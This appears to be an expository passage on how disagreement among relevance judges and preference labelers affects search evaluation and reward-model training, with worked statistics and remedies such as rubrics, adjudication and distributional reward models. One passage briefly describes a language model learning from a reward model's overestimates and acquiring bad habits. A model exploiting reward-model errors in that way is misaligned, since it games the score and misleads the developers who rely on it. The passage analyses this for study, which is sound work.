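Researchers can measure the effect of label disagreement by scoring the same search systems twice, using different judges' labels each time, and comparing the results. The usual scores are recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of found documents that are relevant.

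Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, had eight students or librarians write 48 queries for an experimental system of 1,268 abstracts. Each person judged the abstracts for their own queries, then for six they had not written. The two sets of judgments overlapped by only 30 percent. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques against four answer keys: the query writer's judgments, the second judge's, the documents both had chosen, and the documents either had chosen. The techniques ranked in the same order under all four.

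Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at Cranfield, in England, had found that indexing with single words from the documents worked better than more elaborate schemes, but critics suspected the relevance judgments. To check them, Cleverdon had three specialists in aerodynamics judge the documents again for 42 questions, then recalculated the results for 19 indexing schemes in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (Cleverdon, 1970). The ranking of the schemes based on each specialist's judgments had a correlation of at least 0.921 with the original ranking.

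The largest of these experiments used collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's annual comparison of search systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared 33 systems on one collection and 74 on another. On the first, all three judges agreed on just 30 percent of the documents that any of them called relevant, and pairs of judges agreed on around 40 percent. Yet the ranking of the systems hardly changed when a different judge's labels were used.

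NIST's *Consistency* summarizes this stability with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs of systems that change places. If $d$ is the share of pairs that do, then

$$\tau = 1 - 2d$$

The mean tau between rankings from different judges was 0.938, so about 3 percent of system pairs changed order. For 33 systems, that would be about 16 of the 528 pairs.

Three other experiments described by Saracevic were less uniformly reassuring. In 1979 Kazhdan compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of 30 and found a single change in the ranking of seven ways to represent documents. Burgin's 1992 study used four sets of judgments on cystic fibrosis papers, from the researcher who wrote the queries, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. The averages were similar across the four sets, but individual queries showed many noticeable differences.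 In 1996 Wallis and Thom compared two techniques on only seven queries, and which one performed better depended on the judges, although the scores were always close.

| Experiment | Queries | Overlap between judges | Systems or methods | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton, 1968 | 48 | 30% | 3 | None |
| Cleverdon, 1970 | 42 | Not given | 19 | Slight |
| Kazhdan, 1979 | 60 | Not given | 7 | One change |
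| Burgin, 1992 | 100 | 40% | 6 | None noticeable on average |
| Wallis and Thom, 1996 | 7 | 48% | 2 | Winner changed |
| Voorhees, 2000, first collection | 49 | 30% (three judges) | 33 | Few swaps |
| Voorhees, 2000, second collection | 50 | 33% | 74 | Few swaps |

The overlap figures don't predict which rankings changed. Wallis and Thom's judges agreed the most, but theirs was the only experiment in which the winner changed. The number of queries is a better predictor of whether a ranking changed.

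Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, objected that researchers had hardly studied how variation in judgments affects their measurements. According to Saracevic, Harter dismissed most of the existing experiments because they did not involve real users with real needs. This criticism has some merit, since judges recruited for a laboratory test may resemble one another more than users do. But Burgin's four groups differed considerably in expertise, and the new judgments for Voorhees's second collection came from a separate institution, the University of Waterloo.

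### Why the averages hold

Suppose one search system leads another by 4 points on average, and a new judge changes the gap on each query by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. On a single query, the new judge puts the trailing system ahead 39 percent of the time. Over $n$ queries the random changes partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average change falls to $15/\sqrt{n}$. With 7 queries the lead reverses 24 percent of the time, and with 50 queries only 3 percent.

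Rankings are also stable because many label changes affect both systems equally. If a strict judge rejects a document that both systems found, both scores fall by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

Neither explanation works if the new judge consistently favors one system. Suppose the new judge's preferences lower the leading system's score by 6 points on every query, on top of the random changes. The 4-point lead becomes a 2-point deficit on average. Adding queries then makes a reversal more likely: the ranking reverses 83 percent of the time with 50 queries and almost always with 1,000.

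Voorhees (2001) asked judges to separate highly relevant web pages from merely relevant ones. Some systems were better at finding highly relevant pages and others at finding relevant pages in general, so the ranking of systems depended on which kind counted. Saracevic treats this as contradicting the earlier result, but it may be better to see it as a different experiment, because Voorhees had changed what the systems were supposed to find. Swapping judges mostly adds random changes, whereas a new definition of relevance pushes every query in the same direction.

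Judges' own mistakes can also be random or systematic. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, looked for duplicate and near-duplicate documents in TREC collections. When at least one copy had been marked relevant, the two copies got different yes-or-no judgments 15 to 19 percent of the time. In three of the five collections, the copies in inconsistent pairs were significantly further apart in the judging order than those in consistent pairs, which should not happen if the inconsistencies were pure slips. In one web collection, the copies were an average of 457 documents apart in inconsistent pairs and 207 in consistent ones. Scholer and colleagues also found that similar documents seen earlier swayed judges. A judge whose standard drifts over a long session makes errors that lean the same way for a while,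 and those cancel out less easily than isolated slips.

### What one searcher loses

A person who searches once gets no benefit from an average over 50 queries. Suppose a searcher asks for documents with three index terms and would assign all three to every document they want, but the indexer assigned each term to those documents with a probability of 50 percent. If the three decisions are independent, the search finds $0.5^3$, or 12.5 percent, of the documents the searcher wants. The National Bureau of Standards gave this calculation in a later appendix to its survey of automatic indexing.

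In the paper's own 700 simulated searches over about 20 documents, a searcher using one term found 58.4 percent of the relevant documents when somebody else had indexed them. A three-term search found 26.4 percent. This is somewhat more than the 19.9 percent that independent decisions would have given, so an indexer who agreed with the searcher about one term was more likely to agree about the others. The simulations were small, but 26.4 percent is close to what MEDLINE's indexing would imply. Two MEDLINE indexers shared about 65 percent of their main headings, and $0.65^3$ is 27 percent.

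Errors from wrongly assigned terms also compound when a search combines terms. If half of the documents under each of three terms do not belong there, and the errors are independent, only one in eight of the documents found by combining the terms will belong under all three.

Searchers can protect themselves by asking for documents with *any* of the three terms. At 50 percent per term, that search would find 87.5 percent of the relevant documents. It would also return every other document filed under any of them, so the searcher would have far more to read.

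Lancaster's evaluation of MEDLARS, the predecessor of MEDLINE, shows how indexing problems affected searches on real questions. It covered 299 questions that users submitted over a year. The users judged samples of the articles retrieved, along with other relevant articles from outside the search. On average, the searches had a recall of 58 percent and a precision of 50 percent. Lancaster then identified the cause or causes of 797 cases where a search missed a relevant article and 3,038 cases where it retrieved an irrelevant one.

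| Cause | Relevant articles missed | Irrelevant articles retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | 37% | 13% |
| Searching | 35% | 32% |
| Poor communication between user and system | 25% | 17% |
| Index language | 10% | 36% |

The searches missed about 42 percent of relevant articles, and indexing contributed to the loss of roughly 16 percent of all relevant articles. Cleverdon attributed 60 percent of the failures in his first Cranfield test to indexing, a larger share of failures than in these searches.

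These figures cover all indexing failures, including those not caused by disagreement, and Cooper argued that consistency alone does not guarantee good retrieval. But Leonard's 1975 work linked more consistent indexing to better retrieval, as one would expect when indexers' omissions are partly accidental.

Disagreement can thus hurt searchers yet barely show up in a comparison of systems. If two systems search the same inconsistent index, both miss documents, but the better system usually still scores higher.

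### Search systems that use language models

The early experiments used yes-or-no judgments and long descriptions of what each searcher wanted. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated them on a modern collection with short passages, four grades of relevance and 43 search-engine queries with no descriptions. Eight academics who study search judged the passages again, with two judges per query.

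The bare queries left the judges to guess who was searching and what they needed. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty speaking clearly), one judge pictured someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other pictured a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the link between them, and so rejected nearly every passage. Both readings are reasonable, so the judges would have disagreed however careful they were.

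When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to a yes-or-no decision, kappa between the original judges and the new ones was about 0.3. But the rankings of the search systems remained similar, with a tau of 0.897, meaning that about 5 percent of system pairs switched order, compared with NIST's 3 percent.

Under the new judgments, systems that relied on large language models changed rank more than the rest. Some that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly, but their ranks changed less when a stronger system supplied the first list. Parry and colleagues think this is most likely because the order of the passages influenced the model.

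The researchers also worry more generally that developers have tuned systems against the original judgments for years, either directly or by training new models to imitate successful old ones. To see how far this could go, they scored the new judges' grades against the original judgments, as if a search system had produced them. The best result was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might be better than other people at predicting one judge's opinions without being a better search system.

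A chatbot developer faces the same risk with a reward model, perhaps a greater one, because the developer trains the chatbot to raise the score the reward model gives it. Researchers usually finish a search system before they score it.

### Random mistakes in preference labels

Suppose a share $p$ of labelers would choose response A if they made no mistakes, and each label has a chance $e$ of recording the wrong choice. The share of labels for A will then be

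$$p' = e + (1 - 2e)p$$

If $e$ is below 50 percent, the response that most people prefer still gets most of the labels. A plausible value for $e$ is 20 percent. The labelers who repeated only 68 percent of their choices after three days would have had that error rate if their preferences were fixed and they changed their choices only because of random mistakes, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

A reward model trained on many such labels would keep each pair of responses in the right order but shrink the gaps between their scores:

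| People who prefer A | Labels for A with 20% errors | Score gap without errors | Score gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 84% | 70% | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With more labels, the reward model estimates the figures in the last column more precisely, but it doesn't recover those in the column before it. Multiplying every score by a constant wouldn't recover them either, because label errors shrink large gaps by a larger proportion than small ones. A preference shared by 99 percent of people should have a gap 11 times as large as one shared by 60 percent, but the reward model learns a gap only 6 times as large. If one response contains a dangerous mistake and another is slightly clumsy, the reward model will understate how much worse the dangerous one is. The effect is probably milder in practice, because labelers make fewer errors when the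 choice is obvious.

Random mistakes also make labels less informative. When people split 60 to 40 between two responses, a developer who wants to identify the more popular one with the same confidence needs nearly 3 times as many labels at a 20 percent error rate as with no errors. At a 40 percent error rate, the developer needs about 26 times as many.

So the search experiments apply in part to preference labels. With enough data, a reward model should learn which of two kinds of response people generally prefer, even if the labelers are careless. But the differences Burgin found on single queries apply too, because a chatbot's user sees one response to one prompt.

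Training also concentrates on the responses with the highest scores, where errors do the most harm. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's scores for them differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top response will on average score 2.5 points too high. If the training algorithm rewards that response, the language model learns from the reward model's largest overestimate, so it can pick up bad habits even when the scores are accurate on average.

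### A split of 60 to 40

More labels can't resolve disagreement between people who consistently want different things. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer short or detailed answers, and 60 percent of the labels favor short ones. This could mean that everyone prefers short answers but picks the detailed one by mistake 40 percent of the time. It could also mean that nobody makes mistakes, and 60 percent of people always prefer short answers while the rest always prefer detailed ones.

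| | Everyone prefers short answers, with 40% errors | Two groups, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the short answer | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| A vote of 101 people picks the short answer | 98% | 98% |
| One person makes the same choice twice | 52% | 100% |
| People who get what they prefer if every answer is short | 100% | 60% |

If each person labels one comparison, the two datasets are identical. A reward model trained on either one scores the short answer 0.41 points higher, so training pushes the chatbot toward short answers. This suits everybody in the first case, but in the second, two-fifths of people always get the answer they don't want.

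Ten thousand labels would reduce the margin of error to about 1 percentage point, so the developer could be very confident in the 60 percent figure but still not know what it means. Majority voting would be worse. If 101 people voted on each comparison and the developer kept only the winners, 98 percent of the training data would favor short answers, and the second group's preference would be almost absent.

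The two readers of the dysarthria query are a small example of the second case. A search engine can list some pages for the relative and some for the clinician, but a chatbot usually gives one answer. The tests on contested comparisons showed that the usual kind of reward model doesn't learn how many people would object to that answer.

Real data contains both random errors and lasting differences between groups of people. These groups needn't be demographic, since people with the same background can still differ consistently in how much detail or risk they accept.

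### Changing the votes and the voters

Some public leaderboards rank chatbots by votes between pairs of anonymous responses, and many report the results on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a terse chatbot wins 60 percent of its votes against a thorough one because 60 percent of voters prefer short answers. It would lead by 70 points, and discarding a random half of 10,000 votes would almost never change the order. But if the group that prefers short answers shrank to 45 percent of voters, the thorough chatbot would lead by 35 points, even though neither chatbot had changed.

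The way votes are combined can also decide the winner. In their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues counted how often each of three responses would win if only the most accepted response to each prompt were kept. Response A won on 57 of the 107 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But participants accepted B most often overall, 220 times, compared with 212 for A and 193 for C. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner exaggerates the leader's dominance.

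The rule for ties probably explains A's lead. With three people judging each prompt, each response gets zero to three acceptances, so ties are common. If participants had accepted responses at random at these overall rates, and every tie had gone to the earliest letter, A would have won about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. The first-place finishes are therefore very weak evidence of which response people liked, and a reward model trained on the winners would learn a preference that came mostly from alphabetical order.

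When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labelers from the PluriHarms data, some majority verdicts reversed and mean harm scores moved by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. A hundred people had scored each prompt, so purely random errors should mostly have canceled out before anyone was removed. The shift suggests that the people left out scored differently as a group, though not necessarily wrongly.

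Most of the search experiments replaced the judges with new ones, which is a harder test than resampling the votes of the same people. A leaderboard's operator could run a similar test by ranking the chatbots separately for voters who usually choose the shorter answer and voters who usually choose the longer one. If the same chatbot led both rankings, a change in the mix of those voters would be unlikely to move it out of first place.

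## Remedies tried on preference and safety labels

Libraries tried to make indexers agree by writing rules, training staff and having senior colleagues check the work. AI developers have tried all three with labelers, along with methods that libraries seldom used, such as keeping every labeler's answer. Many recent trials of written rules used AI models as judges because they can cheaply apply two versions of a rule to thousands of items. Those trials are good evidence about the wording of rules but weaker evidence about how people would respond to it.

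### Written criteria

A rubric guides labelers as scope notes and indexing manuals guide indexers. Some developers also publish a model specification, a long document on how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three AI models were given the full text of OpenAI's specification and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. The prompts forced a choice between two values, so they were harder than ordinary requests. Pairs of models agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42.

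In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established theories violated the factual accuracy rule. The specification did not make clear whether an omission could count as inaccurate.

Claude flagged 48 percent of the responses and o3 flagged 36 percent, but this difference in strictness explains only part of their disagreement. Their agreement rate implies that Claude alone flagged about 23 percent of all the responses and o3 alone flagged about 10 percent.

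Rules can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of comparison: those where every principle favors the same response, those where principles conflict, and those where no principle favors either response. When principles conflict, the labeler has to decide which matters more. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites evidence that these priorities vary between datasets and between labelers. The indexers who assigned the same report different numbers of terms, one 2 and the other 17, had the same problem. Longer definitions of "helpful" and "harmless" would not solve it, but ranking the two might.

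In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tried rewriting rules to leave less room for interpretation. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, then had five other AI models apply them to real chatbot conversations. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

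In the rewriting test, one model judged each conversation 12 times, each time using a different interpretive method adapted from law, such as reading the words narrowly or following their broad purpose. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. They chose five rules with high entropy and had a language model rewrite them. For a rule about minimizing threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The first figure is equivalent to one dissenting verdict out of 12 on every conversation, and the second to one dissent on about 8 percent of conversations.

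Another of the five rules originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule only prohibited responses that "promote or condone" them. A judge applying the original might wonder whether a soup recipe fails because it does nothing to oppose torture, but the recipe clearly passes the revised rule. The revision removed a choice from the judge's task, which is how the thesaurus experiments suggested a definition could help.

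The revision also weakened the rule. If a user praises torture, a neutral answer might satisfy the new version but not the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions the researchers selected. Entropy alone could not have revealed such a change, because it measures only whether the verdicts match.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared how rewriting a rubric affected agreement among AI judges with how it affected the judges' agreement with people. Five AI judges scored news summaries, medical answers and conversations. An editor model then rewrote the rubric clauses that had divided the judges most. In a control condition, it rewrote the same number of other clauses. The evaluation took 129,770 judgments and cost $237.

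On the summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65, while the control left it almost unchanged. But the judges' scores moved no closer to those of human experts, with Kendall's tau changing by −0.007, well within the margin of error. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with the experts improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria. The editor had made the judges settle on one reading of each clause, but nothing ensured that it was the experts' reading. Cooper identified the same problem in indexing, where consistency can rise without any gain in quality.

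Rubrics seem to help more when they add information about what a good answer should contain than when they only make the wording clearer. *ResearchQA* (2025) drew rubrics for scholarly questions from survey articles. In its best case, a rubric narrowed the gap between an AI judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

Clearer criteria may not do much to reduce disagreement among physicians. In the HealthBench data, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8 percent of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context mattered more, so adding the patient's age or medication to a prompt looks more promising than rewriting the criterion, though they did not test this by adding the context and asking physicians again.

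Developers can also ask for a separate score for each quality, much as MEDLINE's indexers considered each check tag in turn. A labeler can then record that a response is accurate but cold. This works only if people can tell the qualities apart. In Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists, scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the second score mostly repeated the first. The correlation between scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.901 for one psychiatrist and 0.051 for another.

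A developer who needs one ranking must recombine the separate scores, and the result may differ from an overall judgment. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.656 between people's rankings of essays on one topic under an overall rubric and under separate criteria. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about one pair of essays in six in opposite order.

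### Training and test items

Labelers, like MEDLINE's new indexers, may get some training, such as a presentation, a few practice items and a meeting partway through. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five graduate students in political science marked statements, premises and solutions in citizens' contributions to public consultations. They saw model answers and completed three test items before starting. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss items they had labeled differently.

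Median accuracy then rose from 63 to 77 percent, but the mean rose only from 64 to 66 percent, so the improvement was uneven. Everyone had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group that skipped the meeting. The task is closer to indexing than to preference labeling, since the students were identifying parts of a text.

A pilot round can improve the instructions as well as the labelers. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people label each item. The five labels all differed on only about 1 percent of items, which the paper takes as evidence that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement. This evidence is weak because five people guessing among five equally common labels would all differ on only 4 percent of items, and an unclear rule is more likely to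 divide people between two readings than among five.

Developers can also mix in items with known answers. HumanSignal, a company that sells labeling tools, recommends these for catching misunderstandings that all the labelers share. For preference labels, though, the "known answer" may just be the developer's taste. HumanSignal also recommends repeating items to separate stable judgments from noise.

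Suppose a qualification test has ten comparisons and a pass mark of eight. In seven, the labeler has to spot a factual error. The other three compare a short answer with a detailed one, and the answer key marks the short one as better. A labeler who spots every error but prefers detailed answers scores seven and fails. If 60 percent of applicants prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer detailed ones, two random applicants agree on those three comparisons 52 percent of the time. Among those who pass, agreement is 100 percent, because the test has removed everyone who prefers detail.

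Training and testing should therefore carry over well to facts and the rules of the task. For preferences, they risk selecting people who share the researchers' tastes. The psychiatrists' low agreement after 90 minutes of practice and discussion suggests that even training on a shared rubric has limits.

### Discussion and adjudication

MEDLINE's revisers checked other indexers' work. Labeling teams can similarly let a senior judge settle a disagreement, or ask the labelers to discuss it. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowd workers argued about an item over several turns, so they could answer objections and correct misunderstandings. On a task based on the word-association game Codenames, individual accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent.

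That is a large improvement, but the task had right answers, so one worker with a good argument could show the others what they had missed. Workers comparing a short poem with a long one can't show in the same way that either is better.

Discussion can also produce agreement without better judgments. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes using GPT-4o to simulate experts. Two simulated experts disagreed on 110 remarks and settled 100 of those disagreements by debate, but the procedure matched the real experts' consensus on only 21.8 percent of the 110. In another test, each simulated expert started from the label its real counterpart had chosen, and the debates recovered about half of the consensus labels. Where those starting labels differed, choosing between them at random would have done as well if the real experts always settled on one of the two.

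People feel pressure to conform as well. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who received advice from several AI systems. This pressure helped when the advice was accurate, but the researchers warn that unanimous advice can lead people to follow a wrong majority. A single dissent weakened the pressure and encouraged people to reconsider. Labeling teams could apply this by collecting everyone's answer before discussion and making sure the group hears the minority's reasons.

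To check whether a discussion persuaded people or only made them defer, a developer could ask each person privately for a final answer, then ask again some weeks later. People who had deferred would be more likely to return to the answer they gave before the discussion.

*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) notes that live discussion is slow and expensive, and proposes an AI discussion partner instead. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) suggests getting more from each discussion by having participants discuss an item that divides them, then write a guideline for similar future items. Indexing services did much the same when they turned doubtful cases into house rules. Writing guidelines works well when the rules are unclear, but it can also turn one group's values into policy for everyone.

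### Dividing the budget

Collecting more labels per comparison can show how labelers split, as having many people index the same document showed how indexers split, but it leaves less money for other comparisons.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common approach in which three labelers judge each pair of responses, at $2 to $5 per comparison, and the developer discards pairs with less than 70 percent agreement. A two-to-one split is only 67 percent agreement, so this rule keeps only the pairs on which all three labelers agree.

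Keeping only the comparisons on which all labelers agree removes some careless labels, but it also makes a divided public look much more united. Suppose people prefer response A to response B by 60 to 40. Three random labelers will all choose A 21.6 percent of the time and all choose B 6.4 percent of the time, so 77 percent of the unanimous results favor A. A reward model trained only on those results would learn a score gap of 1.22 instead of 0.41, three times as large as it should be.

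The best division of a budget depends on the question. To estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another, a developer should usually spread the labels over as many prompts as possible. With $N$ prompts and $K$ labels for each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much people's average preference varies between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much people differ on the same prompt. The budget fixes the total number of labels, $NK$, so adding prompts shrinks only the first term. Suppose the first chatbot wins 60 percent of votes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts. A thousand prompts with one label each give a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for 50 prompts with 20 labels each.

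But one label per prompt can't show how people split on it. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated labels based on five datasets, including DICES. They compared a model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's with one whose answers were distorted, and asked how many labels it took to tell the two apart reliably. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than 10 labels per item. Extra labels per item helped most when the measure used the full spread of answers, not just the most popular one.

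In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models to predict how people would split over whether one sentence follows from another. About 10 labels per item gave 87 to 95 percent of the possible improvement in predicting the split, but learning which items were most contested took 20 to 50 labels per item. On DICES, where the labels had only two values, three labels per item gave 90 percent of the improvement in predicting the split.

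### Weighting labelers by reliability

A majority vote counts a careful labeler and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each person is and weights their labels accordingly. Suppose Ana is right about whether a response is harmful 90 percent of the time, while Ben and Carla are each right 60 percent of the time. Ana marks a response harmful, and the other two mark it harmless. If harmful and harmless responses are equally common and the three make mistakes independently, the odds that it is harmful are

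$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The response is therefore 80 percent likely to be harmful, even though the majority marked it harmless. If only one response in ten were harmful, the probability given the same labels would be 31 percent.

The model can estimate these accuracies without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each labeler matches them. It then gives the more accurate labelers more weight, updates the answers, and repeats until they stop changing. The estimates depend on how often each pair of labelers agrees. Ana would agree with Ben 58 percent of the time and with Carla equally often, while Ben and Carla would agree only 52 percent of the time. If everyone does better than guessing and mistakes are independent, these three rates are enough to work out that Ana is right 90 percent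 of the time.

The full model also estimates each kind of mistake separately. A nervous labeler might flag 95 percent of harmful responses but also 40 percent of harmless ones. A "harmless" label from this person is therefore much stronger evidence than a "harmful" one.

*Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* (2024) describes a 2014 study by Rebecca Passonneau and Bob Carpenter that used a model of this general type. The model gave a measure of certainty for each label, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as data from the conventional approach.

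Weighting labelers by their estimated accuracy works well for careless mistakes about matters of fact, but it can treat differences of taste as errors. Suppose three labelers always prefer short answers and two always prefer detailed ones. A model that starts from the majority vote will rate the first three as always right and the other two as always wrong, and it will assign complete certainty to every label.

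### Ties, strength and "cannot tell"

Preference labelers can record degrees, as MEDLINE's indexers did with asterisks, if the interface lets them choose a tie, a strong preference or "cannot tell".

Suppose 100 people compare two responses, and 30 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 have no preference. If everyone must choose one, the labels will split about 55 to 45, just as they would if all 100 had strong preferences and 55 preferred A. A tie option separates these cases. The experts in *ResearchQA* could choose either answer, a tie or "both bad". The "both bad" option also avoids recording the better of two bad answers as good.

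*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with asking people to select every option they consider reasonable. Two labelers who both find a response borderline could disagree if they must choose "yes" or "no" but agree if they can select both.

Participants in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues could accept more than one response, and they did so in 225 of 321 cases, which a forced choice would have hidden.

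These options help only if developers use the extra information. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues let their AI judges answer "ambiguous", but grouped those answers with rule violations in most of their analysis. A developer could instead send such items back for more context or a clearer rule. Strength ratings are also harder to interpret because people use scales differently. One of the psychiatrists averaged 4.19 out of 5 and another 3.64. Asking each person to compare two responses removes a constant difference in strictness, but loses information about whether both responses were good or bad.

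### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also preserve disagreement by storing each person's labels and training a model to predict more than which response wins. Libraries with different users similarly keep different catalogs.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation in human judgment as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They propose that developers recruit labelers the way survey researchers recruit respondents, by defining a target population and setting quotas for its groups. They also want developers to publish every person's labels, as NVIDIA eventually did for HelpSteer2 after first releasing only averages, and to collect ratings and written evaluations alongside comparisons. When a system has to give one verdict, they suggest recording the dissent and its reasons with the verdict, as courts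 do.

They don't report testing these proposals. They also write that labelers' mistakes account for less than a quarter of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but that figure seems to come from the category for errors in the chatbots' responses, so the true share of careless labels is unknown.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues propose that training preserve all acceptable responses instead of picking one winner. For the question about the year of Malaysia's independence, a reward model would then treat both 1957 and 1963 as acceptable. They present this as a goal for future methods and did not train a reward model. Their test counted a response as acceptable only if at least two of three people accepted it, so an answer that mattered to a small minority could be excluded. A lower threshold would keep more of these answers but also more mistakes.

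A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. Two responses might both average 2 points, with nearly everyone scoring the first close to 2 while half of people love the second and half hate it. A distributional model can distinguish them, while the usual reward model treats them the same. In tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, distributional models identified contested comparisons better than ordinary reward models did, but not reliably enough to decide what to do about a single prompt.

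Group-aware training goes further and changes which response the chatbot learns to give. One version, MaxMin-RLHF, aims for the best result for the worst-served group. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer short answers and 40 percent detailed ones, and they score three kinds of answer out of 10:

| Answer | Short-answer group (60%) | Detail group (40%) | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
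| Short | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Detailed | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Short, with an offer of more | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Training on the average favors the short answer, while MaxMin-RLHF favors the compromise. The compromise seems fair here, but MaxMin-RLHF doesn't account for group size. If only 1 percent of users wanted detail, the short answer would average 9.9, and MaxMin-RLHF would still favor the compromise.

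The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. Since personal traits explained so little of the variation in PluriHarms scores, grouping people by how they label may work better. That requires many labels from each person, which most preference datasets don't have.

### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

| Source of disagreement | Remedies that can reduce or reveal it | Cost of a wrong remedy |
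|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | Repeated items, more labels, weighting by reliability | Treating every label as a sincere opinion exaggerates dissent |
| Facts that some labelers miss | Training, reference answers, discussion | A vote lets an uninformed majority win |
| Unclear rules | Pilot rounds, narrower wording, an order of priority | More labels only measure the confusion more precisely |
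| Missing context | Adding the context, "cannot tell" | Experts each imagine a different user |
| No real preference | Ties, accepting several responses | A forced choice looks like a conflict |
| Different tastes or values | Labels kept by person, group-aware training, an open policy decision | Adjudication hides the minority's view |

A remedy can do harm by treating mistakes as real disagreement, or by treating real disagreement as mistakes. If 99 percent of people prefer a safe response to a dangerous one, and labelers make random mistakes 20 percent of the time, about 21 percent of the labels will favor the dangerous response. A distributional reward model trained on those labels would learn that about a fifth of people prefer the dangerous response, even though almost all of the labels favoring it were mistakes.

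Adjudicating a real difference of values causes the opposite error. Suppose a senior psychiatrist rules that every mental health answer must state that it comes from an AI and not a professional. Labelers can apply this rule almost perfectly, so agreement rises. But the repeated disclaimer might put people off seeking help, as one of the three psychiatrists feared cold answers would. If it does, nobody will see this in the labels, because the ruling has removed the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check.

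Developers can lower this risk by asking labelers about a new rule before adopting it. A labeler who says the rule expresses what they meant all along was probably unsure about the wording. One who can apply the rule correctly but still thinks it gives the wrong answer disagrees about values. Developers should record that objection even if they adopt the rule.

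## Machine suggestions and machine labels

The remedies so far mostly change how people label, but a developer can also have software suggest or supply the labels. The National Library of Medicine did both with MEDLINE over two decades, and its experience is a long test of what happens when software learns from people who often disagree.

### From suggestions to first drafts

In 2002 the library began showing its indexers suggestions from a program called the Medical Text Indexer (MTI). As Mork and colleagues describe it, MTI worked from an article's title and abstract. One part matched phrases to medical concepts and converted them to the nearest MeSH headings. Another part found similar articles that had already been indexed and collected their headings. MTI then merged the results into one ranked list.

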